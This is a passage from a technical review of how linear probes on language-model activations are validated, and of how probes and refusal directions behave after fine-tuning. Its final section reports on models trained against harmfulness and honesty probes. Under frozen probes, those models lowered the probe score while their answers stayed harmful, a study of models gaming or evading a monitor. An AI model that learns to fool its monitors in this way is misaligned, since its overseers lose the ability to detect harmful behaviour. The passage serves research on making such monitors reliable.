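| Mean projection | 41 | 79.5% | 94.0% |
| LEACE | 41 | 86.8% | 93.7% |

With iterative projection, random removal lowered accuracy more than targeted removal for two of the three properties tested, so the drop in accuracy was no evidence that BERT used those two. Mean projection and LEACE lowered accuracy more than their random controls for all three. The original conclusion about these properties therefore still holds, but the effects look much smaller.

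A probe's AUROC can differ from 0.5 even when both classes have the same average score. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that AUROC depends on ranking, not on averages. Suppose every negative example scores 0, while 90% of positives score 1 and the rest score −9. Both classes average 0, but the AUROC is 0.9. A nonlinear classifier may also still find the property.

The developer should also test the effect of removing a direction on data that was not used to find it. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), a study of errors by medical language models, removing three directions cut a classifier's accuracy from 51.4% to 25.8% on the data used to find them. On separate data, accuracy changed by only 0.2 points, because the directions had fitted quirks of the first sample.

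### Completeness and selectivity

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured the completeness and selectivity of interventions. An intervention is complete if it fully changes the target property, and selective if it leaves other properties alone. The researchers scored both qualities with separate validation probes, trained on data where the target and the other property were independent.

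For a yes-or-no property, let p be the probability that the validation probe gives to "yes" after the property has supposedly gone. Then

completeness = 1 − 2|p − 0.5|

If an intervention is meant to remove a two-valued property but the probe still gives one value a probability of 0.9, completeness is only 0.2. For an intervention that flips the property, completeness is the probability the probe gives to the new value. Selectivity is 1 minus the change in the probe's probabilities for the other property, as a fraction of the largest possible change. Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, so it is low if either is low.

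In the experiments, BERT had to choose the verb in sentences such as "The boy with the keys locks the door". The target property was whether the subject, "boy", is singular or plural, and the other property was whether the noun nearer the verb, "keys", is singular or plural. The table shows some of the results at BERT's last layer, with each method at its most reliable setting.

| Intervention | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
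|---|---|---|---|
| Flip the property, linear method | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Flip the property, best nonlinear method | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Remove it by iterative projection | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |

The linear flip and iterative projection used the same classifiers, so the gap comes from how each used the directions. Canby and colleagues suggest that removal produces activations unlike those of any real sentence, since a subject is always either singular or plural. The validation probes were not trained on such activations, which may account for some of the low completeness scores. Even so, the risk of unnatural activations is a reason to prefer interventions that give the property another natural value, as patching does.

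The ranking may not carry over to other layers or to larger models. In BERT's first nine layers, nonlinear flips were more reliable than linear ones. A developer testing a harmfulness direction should therefore measure both quantities on the model being tested, using refusal as one of the other properties.

### When a patch works for the wrong reason

Patching can also mislead. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that a patch can change the output through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. Their simplest example is a network that copies its input x to its output through three hidden units:

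h = (x, 0, x)

output = 2h₂ + h₃

Only the third unit carries the input to the output. The first varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and the second could affect the output but is zero for every input. If we take an input of 1 and patch in the component along (1, 1, 0)/√2 from an input of 5, the hidden units become (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if we had patched the third unit instead. This happens because the patched direction combines the first two units, so the difference in the first unit between the two inputs makes the second unit nonzero.

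Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small. The model had to finish sentences in which Mary and John go shopping and John then hands something to the other person, so the right next word is "Mary". The team trained a direction in one of the model's layers so that patching it would change the answer. Patching this direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, while patching the layer's whole activation increased it by 8%. When they first removed the part of the direction that couldn't affect later computation, patching reduced the preference by only 13.5%.

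Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, objected that this last test also rejects sound directions. In the three-unit network, the test removes 80% of the effect of patching the third unit, which Makelov and colleagues treat as the correct unit to patch. Wu and colleagues also noted that the GPT-2 patch changed the predicted name in at most 4.2% of cases, and they saw this as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a partial shift still matters because several components contribute to the answer.

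*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) offers a more practical check: comparing the patch with one that replaces the whole activation at the same place. The paper proves that the effects of perpendicular parts approximately add up to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposing effect.

The earlier two-coordinate example shows how this happens. Patching the whole activation changed the sum by −8. Patching along u changed it by −7, and patching along the perpendicular direction would change it by −1. Patching along (2, 1)/√5, a direction chosen to maximise the effect, changes the sum by −9, and patching along the direction perpendicular to it changes the sum by +1. The optimised patch brings the sum to −3, which is lower than the harmless request's sum of −2.

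CausalGym is a benchmark for methods of finding such directions. In its published results, directions trained to change the output typically scored two to three times as high as patching the whole activation. Tanyel and Ayvaz removed most of this kind of excess in their own experiments by changing only the training objective. In the simple cases their theory covers, the difference between class averages doesn't have this bias, because it is calculated without considering the effect on the output. In the example, patching along the difference between the two activations changes the sum by exactly −8.

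If patching a direction has a large effect but patching the whole activation has none, a developer shouldn't take the effect as evidence that the model normally uses that direction. The comparison doesn't settle whether such effects are illusions, and Tanyel and Ayvaz tested only base models. The comparison also can't detect every misleading patch, because in the three-unit network, patching the misleading direction has exactly the same effect as patching the whole activation.

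### A good direction for reading can be poor for steering

A probe's weights are fit to predict the label, and the later layers may use the activation differently. In the two-coordinate example, a probe with weights (1, −1) separates the harmful request, which scores 2, from the harmless one, which scores −4. But steering an activation along (1, −1) raises one coordinate and lowers the other by the same amount, so their sum stays the same and the reply doesn't change, however large the step.

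Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which they had told to answer true-or-false questions incorrectly. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into features, then ranked the features by alignment with the probe's weights and, separately, by how strongly the model's answer responded to small changes in them. Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both rankings.

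Removing features that ranked high on both lists changed 13% to 27% of answers, depending on how many the team removed. Removing the same number of features that ranked high only for the probe changed 6% of answers, and removing random features changed 1%. When the team ranked the features on half the statements and tested them on the other half, the gap was smaller, with 12.2% of answers changing for shared features and 8.5% for probe-only features. The probe-only features had about five times as much effect on the probe's score as the shared ones.

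The check for general damage was fairly weak. The team confirmed that the model still answered "True" or "False" and that its next-word probabilities had changed little. In a sample of 800 statements, 90 answers changed, 86 of them from "True" to "False". Tiwari and colleagues take this consistency as evidence of causal control, but a general bias towards the word "False" would produce the same pattern. The test is therefore worth repeating with questions where "False" is the correct answer for true statements.

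Other studies also found that good detection didn't guarantee control. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) reports this for models that invent answers to questions about fictional places. In the medical study, steering along the directions produced no reliable improvement, and one component shared by different types of failure made performance 12.1 points worse.

Successful steering also doesn't necessarily show that the model normally uses the direction, because a large enough push may move an activation into a region that ordinary inputs never reach. The developer should therefore compare α with the natural gap between the classes, which is 5 along u in the example. An effect at α = −5 is better evidence that the model normally uses the direction than one that appears only at −50.

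Even an effect from a change of natural size shows only that the change is sufficient to alter the behaviour, not that the information is necessary for it. If a model keeps two copies of a property, changing one may alter the answer, but removing it may do nothing because the other remains. A direction can also be necessary without being sufficient. For example, a model may need a direction that carries sentence position to answer at all, even though changing that direction can't turn a refusal into an answer. The claim that a model uses the probe's direction is strongest when patching along it changes the target behaviour, removing it completely weakens that behaviour, and neither intervention has the same effect along the correlate's direction.

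### Whether a monitor needs causal support

A probe could work by reading a by-product of the property that matters, just as a smoke detector detects fire by its smoke. *Representation Without Control* (2026) calls information "epiphenomenal" if it is present in the activations but has no causal connection to the output. A monitor for harmful requests could still use such information, because it only needs to classify the text. Klein uses text edits to validate probes for this purpose, without claiming that the model uses what they read.

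Requiring causal evidence could also lead a developer to reject good monitors or choose bad ones. If removing the probe's direction has no effect, the probe may still be good, because the removal may have been incomplete or the model may have a backup copy of the information. A developer who picked the direction with the largest effect on refusals would probably get a refusal probe instead of a harmfulness probe.

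Causal evidence matters more when a monitor is used to draw conclusions about the model itself. For example, a probe may be intended to detect when a model believes its own statement is false. If changing the activations along the probe's direction never affects what the model asserts or how it reasons, the probe may only be detecting features of the text. Causal evidence doesn't prove that the model has the belief, but it rules out some simpler explanations.

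Causal evidence is also useful because a representation the model uses should be more likely to survive further training. If later layers need the representation to produce good answers, an update that disrupts it will usually increase the training loss unless those layers adapt too. A by-product can fade or become tied to something else without affecting performance. Dingeto's experiment on Pythia-160M fits this argument, since most of the readability added by the extra classifiers disappeared soon after training continued without them.

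A direction the model uses has only limited protection from fine-tuning, because the earlier and later layers can change together, or the model can learn to rely on something else. None of these experiments compared whether directions the model uses persist through the same fine-tuning better than directions it doesn't use, so the size of any advantage is unknown.

A by-product is therefore a reasonable basis for a request filter if the developer tests it on new conflict sets after every update. Without those tests, even strong causal evidence from the old checkpoint is not enough to trust the monitor on the new one.

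## Whether the direction does the same work after fine-tuning

Even if a direction passed these causal tests before an update, the developer has to repeat them on the new model. They run the same intervention on both checkpoints, using the old probe's direction in the old model and the refit probe's in the new one, and compare how much each model's behaviour changes. Because the checkpoints share an architecture and a starting point, the developer can also copy activations from one into the other, or join the lower layers of one to the upper layers of the other.

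### Matching the size of the intervention

Suppose the average harmful and harmless activations are 5 units apart along the probe's direction in the old model and 10 units apart in the new one. Steering by −5 moves a typical harmful request's activation to the harmless average in the old model, but only halfway there in the new one. If the new model still refuses, the developer might wrongly conclude that it has stopped using the direction. Comparing a step of −5 in the old model with a step of −10 in the new one would be fairer. Laubrock instead measures steps in standard deviations of the activations within a class, which also adjusts for scale.

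The output needs the same treatment, because fine-tuning can make all of a model's answers more extreme:

standardised effect = change in output / standard deviation of the output within a class

Laubrock told models that either 20% or 80% of the texts they were judging came from an AI, and measured how far this moved the log-odds of their answers. In one version of the test, the shift in OLMo 2 7B was 1.35 before post-training and 4.37 after. Dividing the shifts by the spread of the answers gives 2.5 before and 2.4 after. The model's answers had become more extreme in general, but no more responsive to the stated percentage.

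The size of the steering step also needs to be matched between the tested direction and its controls. Laubrock compared each steering effect with those of 100 control directions, matching the steps either by length or by number of standard deviations. As a positive control, Laubrock also steered along the direction in which the model's own answers varied. This direction beat the controls matched by length in 21 of 25 cases, but beat those matched by standard deviations in only 16. In cases where the positive control fails, a lack of effect from the probe's direction is uninformative.

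### Truth directions transfer better than refusal directions

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, tested whether a direction found in a base model still steers its post-trained versions. They gave Llama-3.1-8B four labelled statements and asked it to label a fifth as "TRUE" or "FALSE". They defined the truth direction as the difference between the average activations at the prompt's last token for true and false statements.

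To measure steering on false statements, they took the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE" and averaged it over the statements. If this average is P before steering and P̃ after it, then

intervention effect = (P̃ − P) / (1 − P)

An effect of 1 means the model now labels every false statement "TRUE" with certainty. If steering raises the average from −0.8 to 0.64, the effect is 1.44/1.8 = 0.80. Du and colleagues used a mirrored formula for true statements.

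On the instruction-tuned model, the base model's direction had an effect of 0.66 to 0.90 across six datasets, compared with 0.62 to 0.88 for the tuned model's own direction. A probe built from the base direction came within four percentage points of the tuned model's own probe on every dataset. This is good evidence that the direction plays the same role in this task after fine-tuning. But the team measured the direction at the token where the model produces its answer, so it may partly represent "about to answer TRUE" rather than a belief about the statement.

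The refusal direction transferred much less well. Du and colleagues calculated the direction from harmful and harmless prompts, then removed it from the instruction-tuned model for harmful requests and added it for harmless ones.

| Direction used | Harmful requests refused after removal | Harmless requests refused after addition |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 0% |
| The model's own | 1% | 100% |
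| From the supervised fine-tuned model | 36% | 98% |
| From the base model | 95% | 8% |

A rotation of the whole activation space is an unlikely explanation, because the truth directions in the same models stayed closely aligned. The base model's direction also had little effect even in the base model, where removing it lowered refusals only from 21% to 17%. It may have mainly represented that a request was harmful, with little connection to refusing. But adding it to the supervised fine-tuned model made that model refuse 85% of harmless requests, so some of its effect carried over.

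Du and colleagues also copied activations between checkpoints. They took an activation that one model produced for a true statement and inserted it while the other model was processing a false one. Copying from the base model into the fine-tuned model almost always moved the answer as expected, but the reverse often failed. Evidently, the fine-tuned model's later layers could still use the base model's activations, but the base model's later layers could not always use those from the fine-tuned model. A developer who tested only copying from the base model into the fine-tuned model would miss these failures.

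### Measuring the model's answers with d′

Laubrock wanted to know whether post-training changes what a model represents or how it turns the representation into an answer. That requires scoring a probe and the model's own answers on the same scale. The scale comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate a judge's ability to tell two classes apart from a preference for one of the answers. The sensitivity measure is

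d′ = √2 × z(AUROC)

where z is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. This reverses the earlier formula for two round clouds, so d′ is the distance between the classes in standard deviations. An AUROC of 0.92 gives a d′ of about 2, an AUROC of 0.5 gives zero, and an AUROC of 0.3 gives −0.74.

Laubrock calculated AUROC for the answers from the log-odds of the two answer words. A model that always answers "human" can therefore still have a high d′, as long as it is less confident in that answer for AI texts. A negative d′ means that human texts tend to move the model towards "AI" more than AI texts do. A general preference for one answer can't cause a negative d′ because it shifts every score equally.

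Perfect ranking would make d′ infinite, so Laubrock capped it according to the number of texts. The cap is 4.54 for 748 pairs of statements and 3.64 for 100 pairs. Two probes at the cap may still differ in ways d′ can't show.

### One judgment got worse and another got better

Laubrock tested six base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and their post-trained versions. One task was to judge whether a person or an AI had written a short German chat message, newspaper segment or textbook summary. Probes separated the two classes well, with a median d′ of 1.35 for chats, 2.66 for newspaper segments and 3.70 for summaries. Word-frequency classifiers did at least as well, so the probes could have achieved these results from ordinary wording alone.

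The other task was to judge negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Probes classified these statements as true or false almost perfectly in every model. The table shows d′ for the models' own answers. The authorship figures are averages over the three kinds of text.

| Model | Authorship, base | Authorship, post-trained | Negated statements, base | Negated statements, post-trained |
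|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.09 | −0.52 | 0.06 | 3.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.42 | −0.02 | 1.97 | 4.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | −0.16 | −0.61 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 2 7B | −0.11 | −0.20 | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 0.09 | −0.27 | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 0.19 | 0.13 | 4.54 | 3.80 |

Post-training lowered sensitivity to authorship by an average of 0.34, with a 95% interval of 0.11 to 0.56. The average fall was 0.29 when two more wordings of the prompt were included, but only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and text type showed a fall with all three wordings.

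Post-training greatly improved performance on negated statements in the four models that had handled them poorly. The two Gemma results are less certain because the Gemma base models put only about a fifth of their probability on the two answer words.

### Where the old probe still worked

Laubrock also applied probes from each base model to its post-trained version, and vice versa. At the tokens of the text being judged, this lowered d′ by at most 0.15 on average at any depth. At the last token of the prompt, where the model forms its answer, the average drop in the upper third of the network was 0.7 to 1.9.

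The result for the text tokens is weaker than it looks, because probes on the summaries and newspaper segments often scored at the cap and could have deteriorated without a visible drop in score. The chats are a better test, and the largest loss there was 0.16. This suggests that a text-property probe is more likely to keep working after an update if it reads the text tokens. But such a probe may miss a large change in how the model uses the information.

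Laubrock fitted probes to simple affirmative statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is in India", and tested them on negated ones. In the base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus, these probes tended to rank false negated statements above true ones, with d′ values of −1.28 and −1.43. They apparently detected whether a city and a country belong together, regardless of the word "not". Probes refitted to the same affirmative statements after supervised fine-tuning reached d′ values of +0.69 and +3.05 on negated ones.

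A developer who refitted this probe on the same data and labels could therefore get a probe for a different property, even if the new probe tracks truth better, as it does here. The test score wouldn't show the change, because "the city and country belong together" and "the statement is true" always have the same label on affirmative statements.

### Stitching the layers of two checkpoints

Laubrock used model stitching, which joins the lower layers of one checkpoint to the upper layers of another, to find where post-training had changed the answers. The table gives d′ for Apertus on textbook summaries, with the join after layer 8 of 32.

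| Lower 8 layers | Upper 24 layers from base model | Upper 24 layers from fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| From base model | 0.43 | 0.59 |
| From fine-tuned model | −0.50 | −0.04 |

Replacing the lower layers with fine-tuned ones reduced d′ by 0.93 with the base model's upper layers and by 0.63 with the fine-tuned upper layers. Replacing the upper layers with fine-tuned ones increased d′ with either set of lower layers. The reduction therefore came from the fine-tuned lower layers.

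*Same Targets, Different Computation* (2026) recommends testing a change to the late layers on top of both the base and the fine-tuned early layers, as this table does. In Apertus, the fine-tuned late layers added 0.16 to d′ on top of the base model's early layers and 0.46 on top of the fine-tuned ones. The difference of 0.30 is the interaction, and a positive value means that the late change works better with the early computation it was trained with. A developer who swapped the late layers only within the fine-tuned model would see the 0.46 and overestimate what the late change does on its own.

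The exact figures are somewhat uncertain because two of the hybrids fall outside the range of the complete models. When Laubrock stitched the same checkpoints on a factual task that post-training had barely changed, the hybrids fell outside that range by at most 0.08. But answers on that task were far from chance, while the authorship answers were close to chance, where a small disturbance can easily reorder the texts.

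For negated statements, the improvement came from the middle layers. An OLMo 2 hybrid with its first 8 layers from the base model and the rest from the fine-tuned one still had a d′ of 3.76, but this fell to 0.38 when the first 16 layers came from the base model. In Apertus, most of the improvement also disappeared once the first 12 layers came from the base model.

### Swapping activations at chosen tokens

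Stitching replaces the activations at every token. Laubrock then copied activations only at selected tokens, to distinguish a change in how the model represents the text from a change in what the model does after reading it.

At layer 16 of Apertus, replacing the base model's activations for the text with the fine-tuned model's left its authorship d′ at 0.43. Replacing its activations for the question and answer cue after the text lowered d′ to −0.42. In the reverse swap, the base model's activations after the text raised the fine-tuned model's d′ from −0.04 to 0.41. In the lower layers, the text activations carried part of the change in Apertus but none of it in OLMo 2.

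Negated statements gave a different result for OLMo 2. Copying only the fine-tuned model's activations for the statement into the base model at layer 12 transferred 82% of the improvement, so the base model's upper layers could evidently use a better representation when given one. The largest share transferred this way was 45% in Gemma 3 12B, 23% in Apertus and 19% in Gemma 3 4B. In all four models, the activations after the statement carried the improvement from about the middle of the network onward.

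A successful swap shows where the difference between the checkpoints is at one layer. It doesn't show where the difference arose, because by layer 16 the layers below have already passed information from a statement to the tokens after it.

Laubrock also steered along the direction separating true from false negated statements. In the fine-tuned versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus, steering moved the answers the right way and by more than the controls did. In the base versions it didn't, although the positive control was also weak there. Laubrock measured the effect at the answer token, and so treats it as a consistency check and relies on stitching and swapping for the main conclusion.

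### Giving an existing representation a new role

Laubrock then tested whether training examples could change how a model used what it already represented. He trained five versions of the OLMo 2 base model on the same 20,000 conversations, and four of them also on about 2,000 judgments. For one of the four, these were correctly labelled authorship judgments of news texts.

| Test texts | Conversations only | With correct news labels | With random news labels |
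|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper segments | −0.06 | 2.18 | −0.06 |
| Textbook summaries | −0.12 | 1.39 | 0.03 |
| Short chats | 0.04 | −0.58 | −0.21 |

Training with correct labels made the model's answers much better on two kinds of text and worse on the third, chats. Probes at the text tokens hardly changed in any of the three versions. A probe that Laubrock fitted to news texts in the base model also ranked chats the wrong way round, which plausibly explains the worse answers there. After training with correct labels, the model's answers on individual chats had a rank correlation of 0.68 with this probe's scores, compared with 0.04 after training with random labels. The model had apparently learned to use a representation it already had, even on chats, where that representation was misleading.

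Random labels also made old probes fit worse at the answer token but changed the answers little. A frozen probe can therefore lose accuracy there without behaviour changing to match.

### When the probe is right and the model is wrong

*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* compares probe predictions with the model's answers on a memory task. The prompt pairs several names with one-word tasks, adds distracting text, and asks which task goes with one of the names. A probe predicts the answer from the activation at the last token of the question.

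During reinforcement learning on code, the study's frozen probe lost about twice as much accuracy as a probe refitted at each checkpoint. Over 2,400 steps, the model's own accuracy with ten pairs fell from 59% to 51%. Another held-out probe showed no clear trend over the same run, so it's uncertain how much of the information became harder to read. Refitting improved the probe but did not reverse the fall in the model's accuracy.

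Supervised fine-tuning of OLMo-2-7B had the opposite effect. The model's errors fell from 194 to 58 in 400 trials, and the probe's score rose from 0.787 to 0.953. The rank correlation between the probe's and the model's probabilities rose from 0.367 to 0.667. This closer agreement fits a stronger causal role for the decoded information, but it could also happen if the probe and the model both became more accurate.

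When a probe is right and the model is wrong, the model's output scores may still contain the information the probe used. The paper gives the example of a model that always scores the first of two answers 0, and scores the second −1 when it is correct and −2 when it isn't. The model always chooses the first answer, but you can always tell from its scores which answer is correct. On the errors of a fully trained Pythia-1.4B, a classifier that read the model's answer scores did about as well as one that read its final activation.

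The study also steered Pythia-1.4B at three points in its original training, using a step half as long as the activation. One version pushed the model towards the correct answer, and another pushed it towards the answer the probe decoded. The table shows the share of the model's errors that each push corrected.

| Training step | Towards correct answer | Towards probe's answer | Random direction |
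|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3% | 1% | 2% |
| 8,000 | 80% | 19% | 4% |
| 143,000 | 89% | 64% | 8% |

Pushing towards the correct answer already worked in 80% of cases by step 8,000. The success rate for pushing towards the probe's answer more than tripled after that, but much of the gain may have come from the probe choosing the right target more often, not from a stronger causal role. The layer also differed between checkpoints, which makes the comparison less reliable. When comparing an old probe with a refit, a developer should steer both models towards known labels, so that an improvement in the probe's accuracy isn't mistaken for a stronger causal role.

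### How the training method changes refusal

Two checkpoints can both refuse harmful requests while computing the refusal differently. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B with three methods: ordinary supervised fine-tuning, fine-tuning with added written reasoning that justified each safety decision, and ORPO, a preference-based method. In all three models, the refusal directions from ordinary fine-tuning and ORPO were more similar to each other than to the direction from training with reasoning.

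The parts of the model that affected refusal also differed between training methods. In Llama, after ordinary fine-tuning, one attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) had the largest effect, and it worked against refusal. After training with reasoning, a feed-forward block (which processes each token separately) had the largest effect, and it promoted refusal. After ORPO, the effect was spread over several feed-forward blocks.

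The experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of the training method. ORPO needs pairs of better and worse answers, so Nguyen and colleagues used 11,179 prompts for it instead of the 20,000 used for the other methods. They also calculated the refusal direction from harmful and harmless prompts, so it could mix refusal with harmfulness. Two runs of the same ORPO checkpoint gave different refusal results for 18 of 256 harmless prompts, so small differences between methods could be noise.

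In their steering tests, the same strength evidently disturbed the Llama model much more than the Gemma model, which is why matched units matter. At a strength of 10, the ordinarily fine-tuned Llama model's accuracy on general-knowledge questions fell from 35.5% to zero, while the corresponding Gemma model stayed at 53% to 55% throughout the tests.

In the Gemma model trained with reasoning, steering the layers with the largest refusal direction cut successful jailbreaks by 18.8 percentage points, while steering the layers with the largest patching effects cut them by only 5.8 points. The layers where patching has the largest effect may not be the best ones to steer, so a developer should compare several layers in both checkpoints.

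Measuring how much each layer changed cannot replace these tests. Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, fine-tuned four models on sentiment classification, question answering and translation. The layers that changed most were often not the ones that contributed most to performance. The models were fairly small, with at most 7 billion parameters, and none of the tasks involved safety.

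### Four possible outcomes

Representation and causal role can therefore change separately. In the table below, a representation is preserved if the realigned and refit probes agree on individual inputs, including conflict sets, apart from ordinary differences between two fits. It still counts as preserved if it has rotated in a way that realignment can undo. A causal role is preserved if matched interventions along each probe's direction have similar effects on the same behaviour and control interventions don't have those effects.

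| Representation | Causal role | Closest example | What the refit probe can be claimed to detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preserved | Preserved | Truth directions in Llama-3.1-8B | The same property, used in the same way for the behaviour tested |
| Preserved | Changed | Authorship at the text tokens | The same information, but not the same belief or intention in the model |
| Changed | Preserved | Refusal directions in the base and instruction-tuned Llama models, when added to harmless requests | Whatever now drives the behaviour, which may not be the old target |
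| Changed | Changed | Truth probes fitted to affirmative statements in Apertus | Only that the new activations predict the labels, until new tests identify the property |

The last two examples are imperfect. Du and colleagues didn't realign the refusal directions, and Laubrock didn't steer along the directions from affirmative statements.

The second outcome is usually acceptable for a request filter but not for a deception monitor, which is used to draw conclusions about the model itself. The third outcome is riskier for a harmfulness filter. If the refit probe's direction still controls refusals but now responds to different requests, the probe will pass the causal test even though the filter misses harmful requests that the model answers.

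Many results will fall between these rows because agreement and causal effects vary in degree. The outcome can also depend on which token the probe reads, as it did for authorship. If an intervention has no effect and its positive control also fails, the causal role is unknown, and the developer can claim only what the comparison of readings supports.

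## Refitting after the model was trained against the probe

In the cases so far, fine-tuning had some other purpose, and any damage to the probe was a side effect. A developer can also train against the probe by adding its score to the training loss. The developer hopes the model will stop doing what the probe detects, but training favours any change that lowers the score, whether or not behaviour improves. Researchers have shown that models can learn to evade monitors when trained against them. A refit probe's score is then harder to interpret, because training has acted directly on whatever the old probe read.

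### Two ways to lower a score

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to some request 80% of the time and a harmless one 20% of the time. The probe scores the harmful answers 2 and the harmless ones −2, so the average score is 1.2. Training can lower the average to −1.2 by reducing the share of harmful answers to 20%, or by lowering every score by 2.4 while the answers stay the same.

For small changes, the two effects add up:

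change in average score = Σ [change in p(y)] s(y) + Σ p(y) [change in s(y)]

Here p(y) is the probability of answer y and s(y) is its score. The first sum is a change in behaviour, and the second is a change in the activations for a fixed text. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) splits the training gradient in the same way. If the score is only a reward for the generated text, the gradient contains just the first part. It contains the second part too if it also passes through the activations that the probe reads.

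The second part matters for refitting because it weakens the signals the training probe reads but puts no direct pressure on correlates that probe doesn't read. A new probe may then score well by using those correlates.

### Training against frozen and updated probes

In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, Libon and colleagues (2026) used probe scores as the only signal for making models safer. For harmfulness, they started with Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, which has no refusal training, and a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct with its refusals removed. For honesty, they used the reasoning model Qwen3-14B.

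At each step, the model answered 16 prompts, half of them harmful (or, for honesty, half of them prompts for dishonest answers). The probes scored every token of the answers, and training adjusted a LoRA adapter to reduce

L = L_probe + β L_KL

L_probe = (1/|T|) Σₜ Σₖ max(0, 1 + zₖ(hₜ))

T is the set of answer tokens, and zₖ(hₜ) is the score that probe k gives to token t, with positive scores meaning harmful or dishonest. A token's penalty is zero if its score is −1 or lower. With a single probe, tokens scoring 0.5, −0.4 and −1.2 would have penalties of 1.5, 0.6 and 0, an average of 0.7. The second term, L_KL, penalises changes to the model's word probabilities on benign exchanges, and β sets its weight.

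The team compared a single linear probe with a "polytope", a set of 16 probes that flags a token if any one of them does. The main polytope read nonlinear features of the activations. They also compared three regimes:

- **Frozen:** the probes stay as they were on the original model.
- **Continuously updated:** after each step, the probes train further from their current weights on the new activations.
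- **Retrained:** after each step, new probes replace the old ones.

The table shows how harmful the models' answers to 40 test requests were, on a scale from 0 to 1. For each run, the team considered only checkpoints that kept at least 95% of the original model's performance on general benchmarks, and chose the one that gave the least harmful answers on a separate set of prompts.

| Training probe | Regime | Mistral (0.73 before) | Llama (0.76 before) |
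|---|---|---|---|
| Single linear | Frozen | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Single linear | Continuously updated | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| Single linear | Retrained | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Polytope | Frozen | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Polytope | Continuously updated | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Polytope | Retrained | 0.05 | 0.22 |

With frozen probes, the probe loss fell to zero, but the models stayed largely harmful. Updating the probes made a large difference, and whether they started from their old weights or from scratch mattered much less.

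Honesty also improved with continuously updated probes. On 100 prompts that pressured the model to contradict its stated beliefs, the share of honest results rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a single linear probe, 0.70 with a nonlinear polytope and 0.75 with a linear polytope. These gains are probably somewhat inflated because the team used the same 100 prompts to pick the most honest checkpoint.

Explicit refusals made up at most 1% of the safer models' responses to harmful prompts at the selected, continuously updated checkpoints. More often, the models reinterpreted the request, appeared to comply without giving anything usable, or produced broken text, which was especially common with Mistral. The title of the workshop version, *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals*, emphasises the reinterpretations, but an endless list of numbers also counts as harmless. The loss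 specifies only what the activations should avoid, so it doesn't favour a clear refusal over a broken answer.

Further fine-tuning also undid the safety gains. When the team fine-tuned the continuously updated polytope version of Llama on 400 benign conversations, its harmfulness score rose from 0.09 to 0.83. The same fine-tuning raised the ordinary Llama 3 8B Instruct's score only from 0.11 to 0.12. A developer would therefore have to check both the probe and the model's behaviour after every later update.

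### Why the frozen probe failed

Libon and colleagues attribute the frozen probe's failure to a shift in its scores. The average score fell for both harmful and benign answers, until the harmful average fell below the fixed threshold. If that were the whole explanation, the probe would still rank harmful answers above benign ones as well as before, and a new threshold would repair it.

When Fel and colleagues repeated the harmfulness experiment, the original probe's ranking of answers failed too. They ran 1,000 recorded answers through the trained models and scored them with that probe. Its AUROC fell from 0.87 to between 0.58 and 0.64 within 50 updates, whether the training probe was frozen or updated. A newly fitted linear probe reached 0.84 to 0.86.

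The two findings may be compatible. Libon and colleagues plot the activations for only the first five training steps, during which the classes stay separate in a plane. The frozen probe uses only one of that plane's two directions, so the classes could be separable in the plane and still overlap in the probe's scores. Training after those five steps could also have increased the overlap.

Much of the damage seems to come from backpropagating through the activations that the probe scores. When Fel and colleagues used the same probe's score only as a reward, the original probe kept an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.86. In a more controlled test, they began with a training loss that didn't backpropagate through the model's own scored activations, then added one that did. Adding it cut the original probe's AUROC by 0.15 on Mistral, to 0.67, and by 0.10 on Llama, to 0.74. Each setting had only one training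 run, but AUROC fell in both models.

Training with rewards avoided most of the damage to the probe but didn't guarantee good answers. The best reward-trained models used a class direction from a frozen copy of the original model. They refused 14% to 20% of safe prompts, compared with 2% to 10% for models trained through the probe. With longer training, these reward-trained models produced moralising passages or repeated refusals, which also earned low harmfulness scores.

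### What a 90-degree turn means

In Libon and colleagues' experiments, the weights of the updated and retrained probes were up to about 90 degrees from the original probe's. These angles also reflect noise and fitting, so the class direction is a better guide. Fel and colleagues found that training through the probe rotated the class direction by up to 62 degrees on Mistral and 58 degrees on Llama.

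The original probe sometimes still worked after the class direction had rotated substantially. In one of the reward-trained Mistral models, the direction rotated by about 50 degrees, yet the original probe still had an AUROC of 0.84.

### What the refit scores cover

Libon and colleagues fitted new linear probes to the continuously updated checkpoints and tested them on 250 held-out examples per class. The table gives the AUROC at each model's best layer.

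| Model tested | Mistral, harmfulness | Llama, harmfulness | Qwen, dishonesty |
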